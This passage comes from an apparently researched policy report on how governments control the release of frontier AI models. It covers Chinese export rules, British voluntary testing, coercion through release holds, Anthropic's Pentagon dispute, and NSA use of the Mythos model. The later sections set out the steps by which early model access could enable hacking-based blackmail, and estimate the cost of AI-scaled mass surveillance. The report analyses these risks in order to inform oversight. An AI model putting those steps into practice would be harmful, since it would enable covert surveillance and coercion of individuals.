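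Chinese authorities considered tighter control during 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes three tiers that the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed at a court roundtable in May. Companies could publish basic technology after a filing, frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and the most sensitive technology would mostly stay unpublished. The Ministry of Commerce then met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, both open and closed, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

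On 16 October the ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Its notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026), took public comments until 15 November but required companies to register exports of these technologies immediately. They must identify the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The notice covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad and changes of ownership that put the technology under foreign control. It also applies whenever the ministry tells a company to register, a power that resembles the one American officials use in "is informed" letters.

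The draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. For large models, the reported thresholds are more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranking in the global top ten for ability. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) takes these figures from an account linked to the state broadcaster. The same account said that exports of models trained on China's "core data" would be banned.

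Despite its breadth, the draft favours open-weight releases. The ministry told Xinhua, the state news agency, that publishing AI technology openly would qualify for near-automatic approval, as Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. Technology that is already public is exempt. The rules also do not cover access through a website, an app or a programming interface, but they do cover installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad. The American order in June took almost the opposite approach, treating foreigners' use of a hosted model as an export. China's distinction is easier to apply because it depends on whether the technology leaves the country.

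The first results were permissive. The state-linked account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax quickly completed registration and could publish and license their models abroad. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the notice and published its weights in November. The company described it as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, which would put it above the reported threshold. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot had removed cyber-related data from the model's training and said that it did not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. It is unclear whether officials had asked for this.

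Beijing has practical reasons to stay permissive. Cheung and Wang explain that open weights let foreign developers improve Chinese models, which helps make up for China's shortage of computing power. Government and military users can also run the models offline on classified data. But companies must still apply for approval, even though it is nearly automatic, and once they are used to applying, officials could become stricter without creating a new system.

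### Britain's voluntary tests

Britain's government set up its testing body, AISI, in 2023 and said it was not a regulator. AISI has no legal power to demand a model, delay a launch or require a developer to change anything. A developer gives AISI access to a model, and AISI's staff look for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards. They share their findings with the developer and publish some of them. The developer then decides what to do, as Anthropic did when it launched Fable 5 after AISI and others had tested the safeguards.

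This lack of power may help AISI see more, because a company risks less by showing a flaw to an adviser than to an office that can fine it. That could also explain the reluctance towards the EU's AI Office that RUSI describes. But a developer can withhold a model from AISI or provide it too late for thorough testing. AISI doesn't need permission to test open-weight models, because it can download them. In July, AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities.

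AISI's access to American models also depends on the US government. As worded, the June order against Anthropic's models would have barred AISI's British staff from accessing them.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Britain plans to promote it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The proposal gives nobody the power to block a release. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September, but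 AISI's testing remains voluntary.

### The four systems compared

The American column covers both the voluntary framework and the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

| | European Union | China | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Interim Measures of 2023; export rules | None; developers volunteer | Executive Order 14409; export-control law |
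| Published criteria | Yes, some of them vague | Yes, but applicants may not learn why they failed | No pass mark, because AISI doesn't approve models | Classified threshold and unpublished framework |
| Who decides | The Commission | The CAC; the Ministry of Commerce for exports | The developer | Formally the developer under the framework; the Commerce Department under export control |
| Time limit | No wait before release; deadlines for each information request | None known; Beijing reports an average of two months | None | Up to 30 days before partners get access; none for an export order |
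| Appeal | EU courts | General administrative law, perhaps with weaker rights because the process is a filing | No decision to appeal | No enforceable rights under the order; very narrow review of export controls |
| Is lawful speech judged? | Not directly, though manipulation counts as a risk | Political content is central to the test | No | The order covers only cyber ability |

The EU's Code of Practice bears on speech because it lists "harmful manipulation" among the systemic risks, alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A regulator can measure how effectively a model deceives people without judging the opinions in its output, but the boundary between capability and opinion is less clear here than it is for hacking.

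Publishing the criteria does not by itself prevent abuse. China's criteria are more detailed than those of the United States, and they openly require political conformity. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the American review is still limited to cyber ability.

*Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) uses China to warn that a narrow safety review can turn into political control. The Chinese record supports only part of that warning. Officials made registration stricter by withholding approval, but the Interim Measures named socialist values from the start. China therefore shows how well release control can enforce political limits when a government intends it to, but it isn't an example of a politically neutral safety test that later became a tool of censorship.

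## How could power over releases be used to coerce companies and other countries?

A government that can delay a model can ask the developer for a favour in return for allowing its release. Officials may never have to impose the delay, or even mention it, if the developer expects to lose more by refusing than by agreeing. This is most likely when waiting is expensive, the criteria for release are secret and the developer cannot appeal. Countries that rely on American models face similar pressure, though they have more ways to escape it.

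### What the threat of a delay is worth

Suppose an official asks something of a developer that cares only about money, and the developer may face a hold on its next model if it refuses. It should give in to any demand that costs less than the loss it expects from refusing. That expected loss is the increase in the chance of a hold, times the length of the hold in days, times the money lost per day.

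Suppose that refusing raises the chance of a hold by 0.2 (20 percentage points), that the hold would last 30 days and that each day is worth $20 million. The expected loss from refusing is 0.2 × 30 × $20 million = $120 million. The developer would accept a demand that cost it $100 million and reject one that cost $150 million. The table changes one or more of these made-up figures at a time.

| Situation | Added chance of a hold | Length | Value of a day | Expected loss from refusing |
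|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.2 | 30 days | $20 million | $120 million |
| Public criteria and a quick appeal | 0.02 | 30 days | $20 million | $12 million |
| Secret criteria | 0.4 | 30 days | $20 million | $240 million |
| No time limit | 0.2 | 90 days | $20 million | $360 million |
| Secret criteria, no time limit and a launch the company can't plan | 0.4 | 90 days | $25 million | $900 million |

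Keeping the release criteria secret mainly affects the chance of a hold. When the criteria are public and a model meets them, officials have to invent a reason to hold it, and a judge or journalist may notice. Secret criteria let officials present any hold as a safety decision. The developer also can't tell how likely a hold would be if no one were pressuring it, so it may give in even to a remark that nobody meant as a threat.

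If a hold has no time limit, the developer has to allow for a much longer delay. Executive Order 14409 sets no limit on the wait between partner access and public release, and an export-control order has no time limit at all.

The loss from each day of delay is the hardest figure to estimate. Customers may buy a delayed model later, so a company's daily sales overstate its loss. But a model earns most while it is ahead of its rivals, and a 30-day hold uses up a sixth of a six-month lead. Uncertainty about the release date adds to the cost and may frighten investors at a bad time. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* cites a report that OpenAI was considering postponing its initial public offering, and suggests that the industry's relationship with an unpredictable government was probably part of the reason.

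The calculation covers only one demand, but a company that releases several models a year will need officials' approval repeatedly. One concession may invite another demand, so a developer might refuse even a demand that is easy to meet. Officials have less reason for restraint, because delaying a release does the government little harm, especially if its own staff can use the model while everyone else waits.

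### What officials could ask for

An official could demand that the armed forces or intelligence agencies be free to use a model for purposes the developer forbids. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a demand like this, although officials backed it with threats about contracts rather than releases.

Officials could also demand changes to a model's political answers, as China does openly through its registry. President Trump has signed an order against "woke AI" that applies to the models federal agencies buy. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine the administration going further by secretly making content rules a condition of release. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Such rules would be hard to hide completely, because researchers can ask successive versions of a model the same political questions, although a change in the answers wouldn't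 reveal who had asked for it.

A government might want money or shares instead. In August 2025 the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the American government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licences. The same month, the government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, paying with grants it had already awarded the company. Neither deal involved an AI model, but a developer that needs clearance to release one depends on the government in much the same way as a chipmaker that needs an export licence.

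Officials can also use release decisions to favour particular customers or competitors. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in June that the government would approve access to GPT-5.6 "customer by customer". RANE reported that, on the day OpenAI announced its preview, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to offer Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations. In both cases, some organisations got a tool that their competitors lacked.

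The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank with close ties to the Democratic Party, describes two hypothetical abuses of such choices. The administration could secretly treat the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. Or the president could hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor, perhaps one in which he or his family had invested.

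The example of the two parties is plausible because party committees need cyber defence. Russian intelligence officers broke into the Democratic National Committee's network in 2016. An official could cite that need to give one committee early access and not invite the other. But under the executive order the developer helps choose the partners, so its staff would know who was on the list and could tell reporters. The advantage might also be small if the preview lasted only a few weeks, unless those weeks came just before the vote.

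### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

The best-documented attempt to coerce an AI developer was over restrictions on a model's use, not its release. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

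In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the negotiations. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

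On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and make it supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic could hardly be both a danger to national security and essential to it, but either step would harm the company if it refused.

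Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes.

One was section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in section 4713 of title 41, which has a similar definition but refers to people who "otherwise manipulate" a product. Challenges under the 2018 law must go to the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic had to sue in two places. The courts have made four main rulings, all in 2026.

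| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Lin temporarily blocked Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the section 3252 designation |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | The judges refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and cancelled the section 3252 designation |
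| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | The judges upheld the section 4713 designation by two votes to one |

Lin's August ruling did not end the dispute. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still bars the military and its contractors from using Claude, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

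#### Why the courts disagreed

The disagreement stems partly from the statutes' wording. Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas read "manipulate" in the 2018 law to mean skilfully controlling something, with or without a bad motive. The majority focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been concerned with deception by "nefarious actors". She objected that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk merely for being willing to enforce its own contract.

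The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. Lin found that it had punished Anthropic for criticising the government. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "a master class in arrogance", and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, had complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael told Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The D.C. Circuit's majority concluded instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

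Judge Lin relied on unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The appeals judges were more concerned with the refusals that Anthropic trains into its models before delivery, which had stopped government users' tasks more than once. Both can be true, because a company can build refusals into a model without having any control over it afterwards. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why those tests would miss such a problem.

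Thayer (2026) argues the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer, who works at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders have good reason to avoid a model that may refuse a task in the middle of an operation. That is a strong argument for buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon may do, but it doesn't justify Hegseth's order, which would have made a company that sells boots to the army stop using Claude for its accounts.

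The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to any AI company. At a hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. If unpredictability and distrust are enough, officials can exclude an AI supplier largely because they distrust it. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling turned a law against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive tool.

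#### What the pressure achieved

Anthropic did not give in, although it told Lin's court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It said that dropping the restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A developer that cared only about money might have agreed to drop them. Any estimate of a government's leverage therefore has to include what a developer would lose by conceding, as well as the sales it would lose by refusing. A company that concedes may lose staff who joined because of its principles, or customers who trusted its promises.

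The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that many of them had never raised its concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of the break. In September the Pentagon's chief technology officer said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers also contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Officials failed to change Anthropic's terms, but they showed its competitors that a company could lose business by refusing.

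The administration has since tried to limit suppliers' control by other means. Constantin reports that a presidential memo in June barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model without the government's approval if the armed forces depend on it.

### Was the June directive retaliation?

Some observers saw the Commerce Department's June directive, which took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, as more punishment for Anthropic. No court has decided whether it was, but the test Lin applied to the Pentagon's measures is a useful guide. Anthropic had to show that its protected speech was a substantial reason for those measures, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without that speech.

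There are several reasons for suspicion. The administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts. In March, Lin had called the administration's earlier measures "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. MLex's *US DoD rejects reconsideration of Anthropic supply chain risk determination* (2026) reported that the Pentagon formally refused to reconsider its designation on 3 June. The directive followed nine days later. The published justification was thin, and cybersecurity experts thought officials had exaggerated the danger, according to Gizmodo.

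But the directive also followed the launch of two unusually capable models and a warning about their safeguards, reportedly from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and a partner in Project Glasswing, so it had little to gain from a campaign against Anthropic.

The government's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence that the concern was genuine. OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon than Anthropic was, yet officials restricted GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic, reportedly phoned Altman to advise against even a limited launch until other agencies had agreed. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" abilities. If the administration had only wanted to hurt Anthropic, it would have had no obvious reason to delay a competitor that could have taken Anthropic's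 customers.

Some officials also wanted to work with Anthropic. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the administration defending the Pentagon's designation while looking for ways to adopt Mythos. The White House had been preparing a way for agencies to get around it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. The June directive did not apply to Anthropic's other models, and the government withdrew it after 18 days. The Center for American Progress, which has criticized the administration, accepts that the action "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar.

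OpenAI got gentler treatment than Anthropic, with a limited launch instead of a complete shutdown. This could reflect favouritism, or the fact that OpenAI had agreed to wait while Anthropic had declined a request to pause. Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which a company on good terms with the administration launched a similar model against officials' wishes, and no such case is known.

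In public posts during the Pentagon dispute, Trump and Hegseth connected the punishment to Anthropic's attitude. Nobody has produced a comparable statement about the June directive. The public evidence fits a real concern about hacking and annoyance at Anthropic's refusal to pause better than revenge for the Pentagon dispute. The dispute may still have made officials quicker to use such a blunt measure, and the Commerce Department's internal records could show whether it did.

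Other developers can react to the directive without knowing its motive. If they believe, rightly or wrongly, that the government treats its critics more harshly, they will expect criticising it to make a hold more likely. Publishing the evidence behind the directive would have reduced this effect.

### Leverage over other countries

In what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, a state cuts others off from a network. In 2012, for example, European sanctions forced SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to disconnect Iranian banks. The effect is strongest when the network's hubs are hard to replace, as they often are, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs that others already use.

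Control over hosted AI models gives a government less leverage than control over SWIFT. A bank can't replace SWIFT on its own, because the banks it deals with would have to move too. A software company can often switch to another AI model by changing a small part of its code, and it doesn't need anyone else to switch. The strength of a threat to cut off a model therefore depends on how much better that model is than the best available substitute.

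#### The loss of Fable 5 and the limits on Mythos

The June directive showed foreign customers how quickly they could lose access. Constantin reports that developers in India lost the two models overnight. This was not coercion of a foreign country, because the American government made no known demand of India and Americans lost access too. But the directive made no exception for citizens of allied countries, and foreign businesses had no obvious way to contest a letter addressed to a company in San Francisco.

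Europe was already at a disadvantage with Mythos. All eleven launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple and JPMorgan Chase, are headquartered in the United States. European hospitals and banks benefit when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in software they share with Americans. But the partners have less reason to check software that only Europeans use, and European defenders without access to Mythos could not use it to check that software themselves.

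In April, Anthropic proposed expanding access from about 50 organisations to 120, and the White House objected. According to The Next Web, an unnamed official cited the risk of misuse and said Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without worsening service for the federal government, including the National Security Agency. Misuse is a safety concern, but the objection about computing power put the government's own use ahead of other organisations' defences. If access is scarce, an ally may have to compete for it with American intelligence agencies.

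Officials could use this scarcity as leverage. The United States might offer an ally early access in return for a trade concession or for matching its restrictions on technology sales to China, and hint that if the ally refused, it would have to wait with everyone else. No such demand has become public. The reported terms of the American framework do not make clear whether foreign governments can be trusted partners, so officials could still grant that status as a favour.

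#### How countries can escape

A country can reduce this pressure by finding another supplier, such as a Chinese developer. Downloaded weights are especially useful because neither the US nor the Chinese government can switch them off.

The lag between closed and open models roughly measures the remaining leverage. In November, a country without access to the best American models could have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched June's Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests. By that measure, losing access would have set the country back about five months. That delay could be serious for defenders during a wave of new attacks but tolerable for a company that uses AI to summarise documents.

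Chinese models don't remove the dependence entirely, because Beijing can restrict later versions. A country that uses a model hosted in China has only changed which government can cut it off. Home-grown models avoid this problem but are expensive to develop. Mistral, a French developer, has been building models for defence, which Constantin presents as one of the lessons European laboratories have drawn from American events.

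A domestic supplier can still disagree with its government. The EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so, as Constantin points out, a European developer that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract and would have no regulator to appeal to. Moving AI development to Europe would protect European users from an American cut-off, but developers there would still need protection from pressure by their own governments.

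### Do governments already have this leverage?

Long before governments began reviewing models, they could put pressure on AI companies through their large software purchases, competition law and controls on exports of the chips that AI needs. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with losses in the billions without holding back any release. On this view, companies would be almost as exposed to pressure if governments had no control over releases.

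This objection is partly right, but release control gives officials more power over a company than procurement does. The Pentagon can lawfully choose another supplier, and Anthropic would then lose some government business. Hegseth also tried to make contractors cut all ties with the company, but a judge stopped him. The June directive, by contrast, took two models away from every customer.

Competition law can affect a whole company too, but slowly. The Justice Department sued Google over its search business in October 2020, and a judge ruled that Google had broken the law in August 2024. The government had to prove its case in public before it could impose a remedy. Under the June directive, Anthropic lost its models before it argued about the evidence. A release review also gives officials a new chance to apply pressure with every model, whereas a competition case is usually a single long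 dispute.

Judges also scrutinize procurement penalties more closely than they usually do export-control orders or informal requests. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 23 days after the formal designation and later ruled on the full record. The D.C. Circuit was more deferential, but it still examined the statute, the evidence and Anthropic's constitutional claims.

The objection is stronger for foreign countries. American control over advanced chips gives Washington more lasting power than control over models, because chips can't be downloaded as open-weight models can. Countries that build their own models or run Chinese open-weight ones still need hardware, and the best hardware depends on American designs. But a ban on chip exports limits what a country can build over several years, and the chips it already has keep working. Losing access to a hosted model can disrupt the country's businesses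 the same day.

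## How could early access to models be used for surveillance and blackmail?

A government that gets a powerful model before anyone else can use it against people who have never dealt with the company that made it. If the model finds a flaw in an email service, an intelligence agency could read users' messages until someone fixes it. Officials could then use what they read to threaten a judge, a journalist or a political rival. There is no public evidence that any government has done this with an AI model. But American agencies did similar things with older tools in the 1960s, and one of them, the NSA, now reportedly uses Anthropic's Mythos.

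### The steps from access to blackmail

An agency would have to complete every step in this table to turn early access into blackmail.

| Step | What it requires | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model early | A working copy or a loosely supervised connection | Giving outside defenders the model at the same time; enforced limits on use |
| Finding flaws others don't know about | Skilled staff, computing power and software to examine | Software makers finding the same flaws with similar models |
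| Keeping a flaw secret | A decision not to warn the software's maker | A disclosure rule, objections from another agency, or a leak |
| Obtaining private data | A target who uses the flawed software, and either legal authority or a willingness to break the law | A court, a fix, or a service that never stored the data |
| Analysing the data | A model that carries out the task | A model that refuses, or an inspector who checks the records |
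| Putting pressure on a person | Damaging material and someone willing to deliver the threat | A target who resists or goes public |

The first five steps are also part of ordinary espionage against foreign governments, which American law largely permits, so abuse is hard to spot early. An inspector who learned that the NSA was keeping quiet about a flaw in a popular phone could not tell from that alone whether the target was a foreign general or an American senator.

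Early access helps most with finding software flaws and exploiting them before anyone fixes them. It matters much less for analyzing data, because an agency that already has the data can sort through it with any good model, including one it downloads. Agencies also hold a great deal of data that they obtained without hacking.

One successful break-in to a central government database can expose a whole population's records. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that governments are moving citizens' records into central identity systems and databases just as models make it cheaper to search those systems for flaws. The campaign group also notes that a model, unlike a human researcher, can examine large amounts of code without tiring.

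### The NSA's two roles

The NSA breaks into foreign systems to gather intelligence and also helps protect the American government's most sensitive networks. These jobs can conflict, because a flaw that lets the agency into a foreign ministry may also expose American hospitals.

Executive Order 14409 also made the agency responsible for deciding which models to label covered frontier models. The government may ask to see these models up to 30 days before other partners do. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), stresses that this power went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

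The NSA can assess a model even if its developer refuses to hand it over. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The agency shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company may not learn how its model scored.

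There is a good case for choosing the NSA, since few other organisations can judge how well a model breaks into computers. But the agency also benefits from the outcome, because the models that most deserve the label on safety grounds are the ones its hackers would most like to have. Outsiders therefore can't learn much about the agency's motives from a designation. They could learn more from how long it kept a model and what its staff did with it, but they can't see either.

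### What is known about the NSA's use of Mythos

The NSA had access to Mythos before the executive order existed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the agency was using Mythos Preview. The Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before. It was unclear what the agency was using the model for. Other organisations with access mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

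In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos "for offensive cyber operations", according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. About six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* adds that the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran. Curry's (2026) *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the engineers were showing officials how to use the model and building custom applications, but that it was unclear whether the NSA had used it in live operations.

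The government has also used Mythos for defence. Tests with the model uncovered vulnerabilities in secret American government systems, according to *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

The accounts of offensive use all go back to one newspaper report with anonymous sources, so repetition by other outlets doesn't make it more reliable. If the report is right, the NSA was preparing to use an exceptional model for foreign espionage, which it is legally authorized to do. The report doesn't suggest that the agency used the model against Americans or blackmailed anyone.

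Anthropic gave the NSA access to Mythos while deciding for itself who could have the model, so the NSA did not need government control over releases to get it. The closest known link between such control and the NSA's use of Mythos is the White House's refusal to let Anthropic expand Project Glasswing. An official justified the refusal partly by citing the computing power that the NSA and other federal users needed.

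### How the government decides whether to disclose a flaw

American agencies are supposed to decide together whether to warn a software maker about a flaw or keep it for their own use. They do this through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which the government created in 2010. It covers zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. Zetter Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the main steps:

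1. The agency that finds a flaw sends a description to the VEP's secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members, which include the CIA and the departments of Justice, State and Homeland Security. They have five days to say how either choice would affect their work.
3. If they can't agree, the review board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw. If the board chooses secrecy, it reconsiders every year, or sooner if criminals or foreign hackers start using the flaw.

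A charter published in 2017 made the National Security Council responsible for overseeing the process and the NSA for running the secretariat. The charter favours disclosure unless there is an overriding intelligence, law enforcement or national security reason for secrecy.

The process has large gaps. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that in the early years the NSA alone reviewed the flaws it found, though the rules required other agencies to take part. Agencies don't have to submit a flaw that they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government on similar terms. Most of the process is policy, not law, so a president can rewrite it after notifying Congress's intelligence committees.

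Officials have said that they disclose more than 90% of the flaws they review, but the public can't check this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept. The share disclosed would be 91% if it kept four flaws, but 28% if it kept 100. Ten of the 39 were flaws the government had held back in earlier years. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the disclosed flaws the makers later fixed.

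### What early access adds to that decision

The main security argument for disclosing a flaw is that somebody else may find it. If nobody outside the government has a comparable model, that risk is lower and keeping the flaw secret looks safer. The risk rises sharply once other people get the model. An agency exploiting a flaw therefore benefits from each week that release is delayed, even if the delay does nothing for public safety. Under the executive order, the NSA helps run the pre-release review.

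A strong model could also produce more flaws than the board can consider. Suppose officials find 1,000 in a 30-day test with about 21 working days. That is roughly 48 per working day, more than the government disclosed in all of fiscal 2023. Jason Healey, a cybersecurity scholar at Columbia University, and Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the process must change to handle the coming surge of AI-discovered flaws. If the board falls behind, the flaws it hasn't decided on stay secret by default.

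Some flaws found this way might not go to the board. Flaws that officials discover with a borrowed model seem to fall within the VEP, which covers flaws found by the government and its contractors. But the executive order also provides for nondisclosure terms between the government and the developer, and such terms already exempt purchased flaws from review. The order's terms are probably meant to protect the developer's secrets, and an agency would be stretching them if it used them to avoid review. The order, as published in the Federal Register, does not mention the VEP, privacy or surveillance, so the unpublished framework would have to address the question.

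Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, could make it harder to keep flaws secret. Companies and open-source developers take part in it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The National CIO Review's *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ to Coordinate AI Cybersecurity Defenses* reports that officials said the clearinghouse would use Mythos to look for flaws, and that there were so many findings that they had to be reviewed jointly before being disclosed or fixed.

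If several agencies and companies know about the same flaw, one agency can't easily hide it. But through a clearinghouse, the government also learns about flaws that private companies have found but not yet fixed. Gold Eagle would protect the public better if the NSA had to submit the flaws it finds and could not exploit flaws found by others, but the executive order requires neither.

When Mythos finds a software flaw, Anthropic has people check it and then notifies the software's maker before anyone else, according to SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability*. The maker can then repair the flaw, but a government agency using the same model could keep it secret and use it to break into systems.

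### Why AI removes an old limit on surveillance

Governments have long been able to collect more information than they could read. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informants. Few governments could afford that, and even the Stasi could not follow everyone closely.

The NSA ran into the same limit. From 1945 to 1975, the agency and its predecessors obtained copies of international telegrams from American telegraph companies in a programme called SHAMROCK. In the programme's last years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. At that rate, they would have needed more than 55 years to review 100 million.

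With enough computing power, a language model can read 100 million messages in days. If each message is 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model processes) and processing a million tokens costs $1, reading all 50 billion tokens would cost $50,000. The $1 price is an assumption, but even at ten times that price, the total would be small for an intelligence agency.

The model would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one message in a thousand, people would have to check 100,000 false alarms, about three weeks' work for the SHAMROCK analysts. An agency looking for damaging material on a few hundred legislators could tolerate that workload. The agency could also ask the model broader questions than a keyword search allows, such as which officials seem to be hiding a debt, an illness or an affair.

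Needing many readers was expensive, but it was also a safeguard, because any of them could refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. An agency that needs only a small team has fewer potential whistleblowers. A model could be trained to refuse such work, but governments may object to limits set by suppliers. The Pentagon, for example, demanded that Anthropic drop its ban on mass surveillance of Americans.

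### The FBI's letter to Martin Luther King

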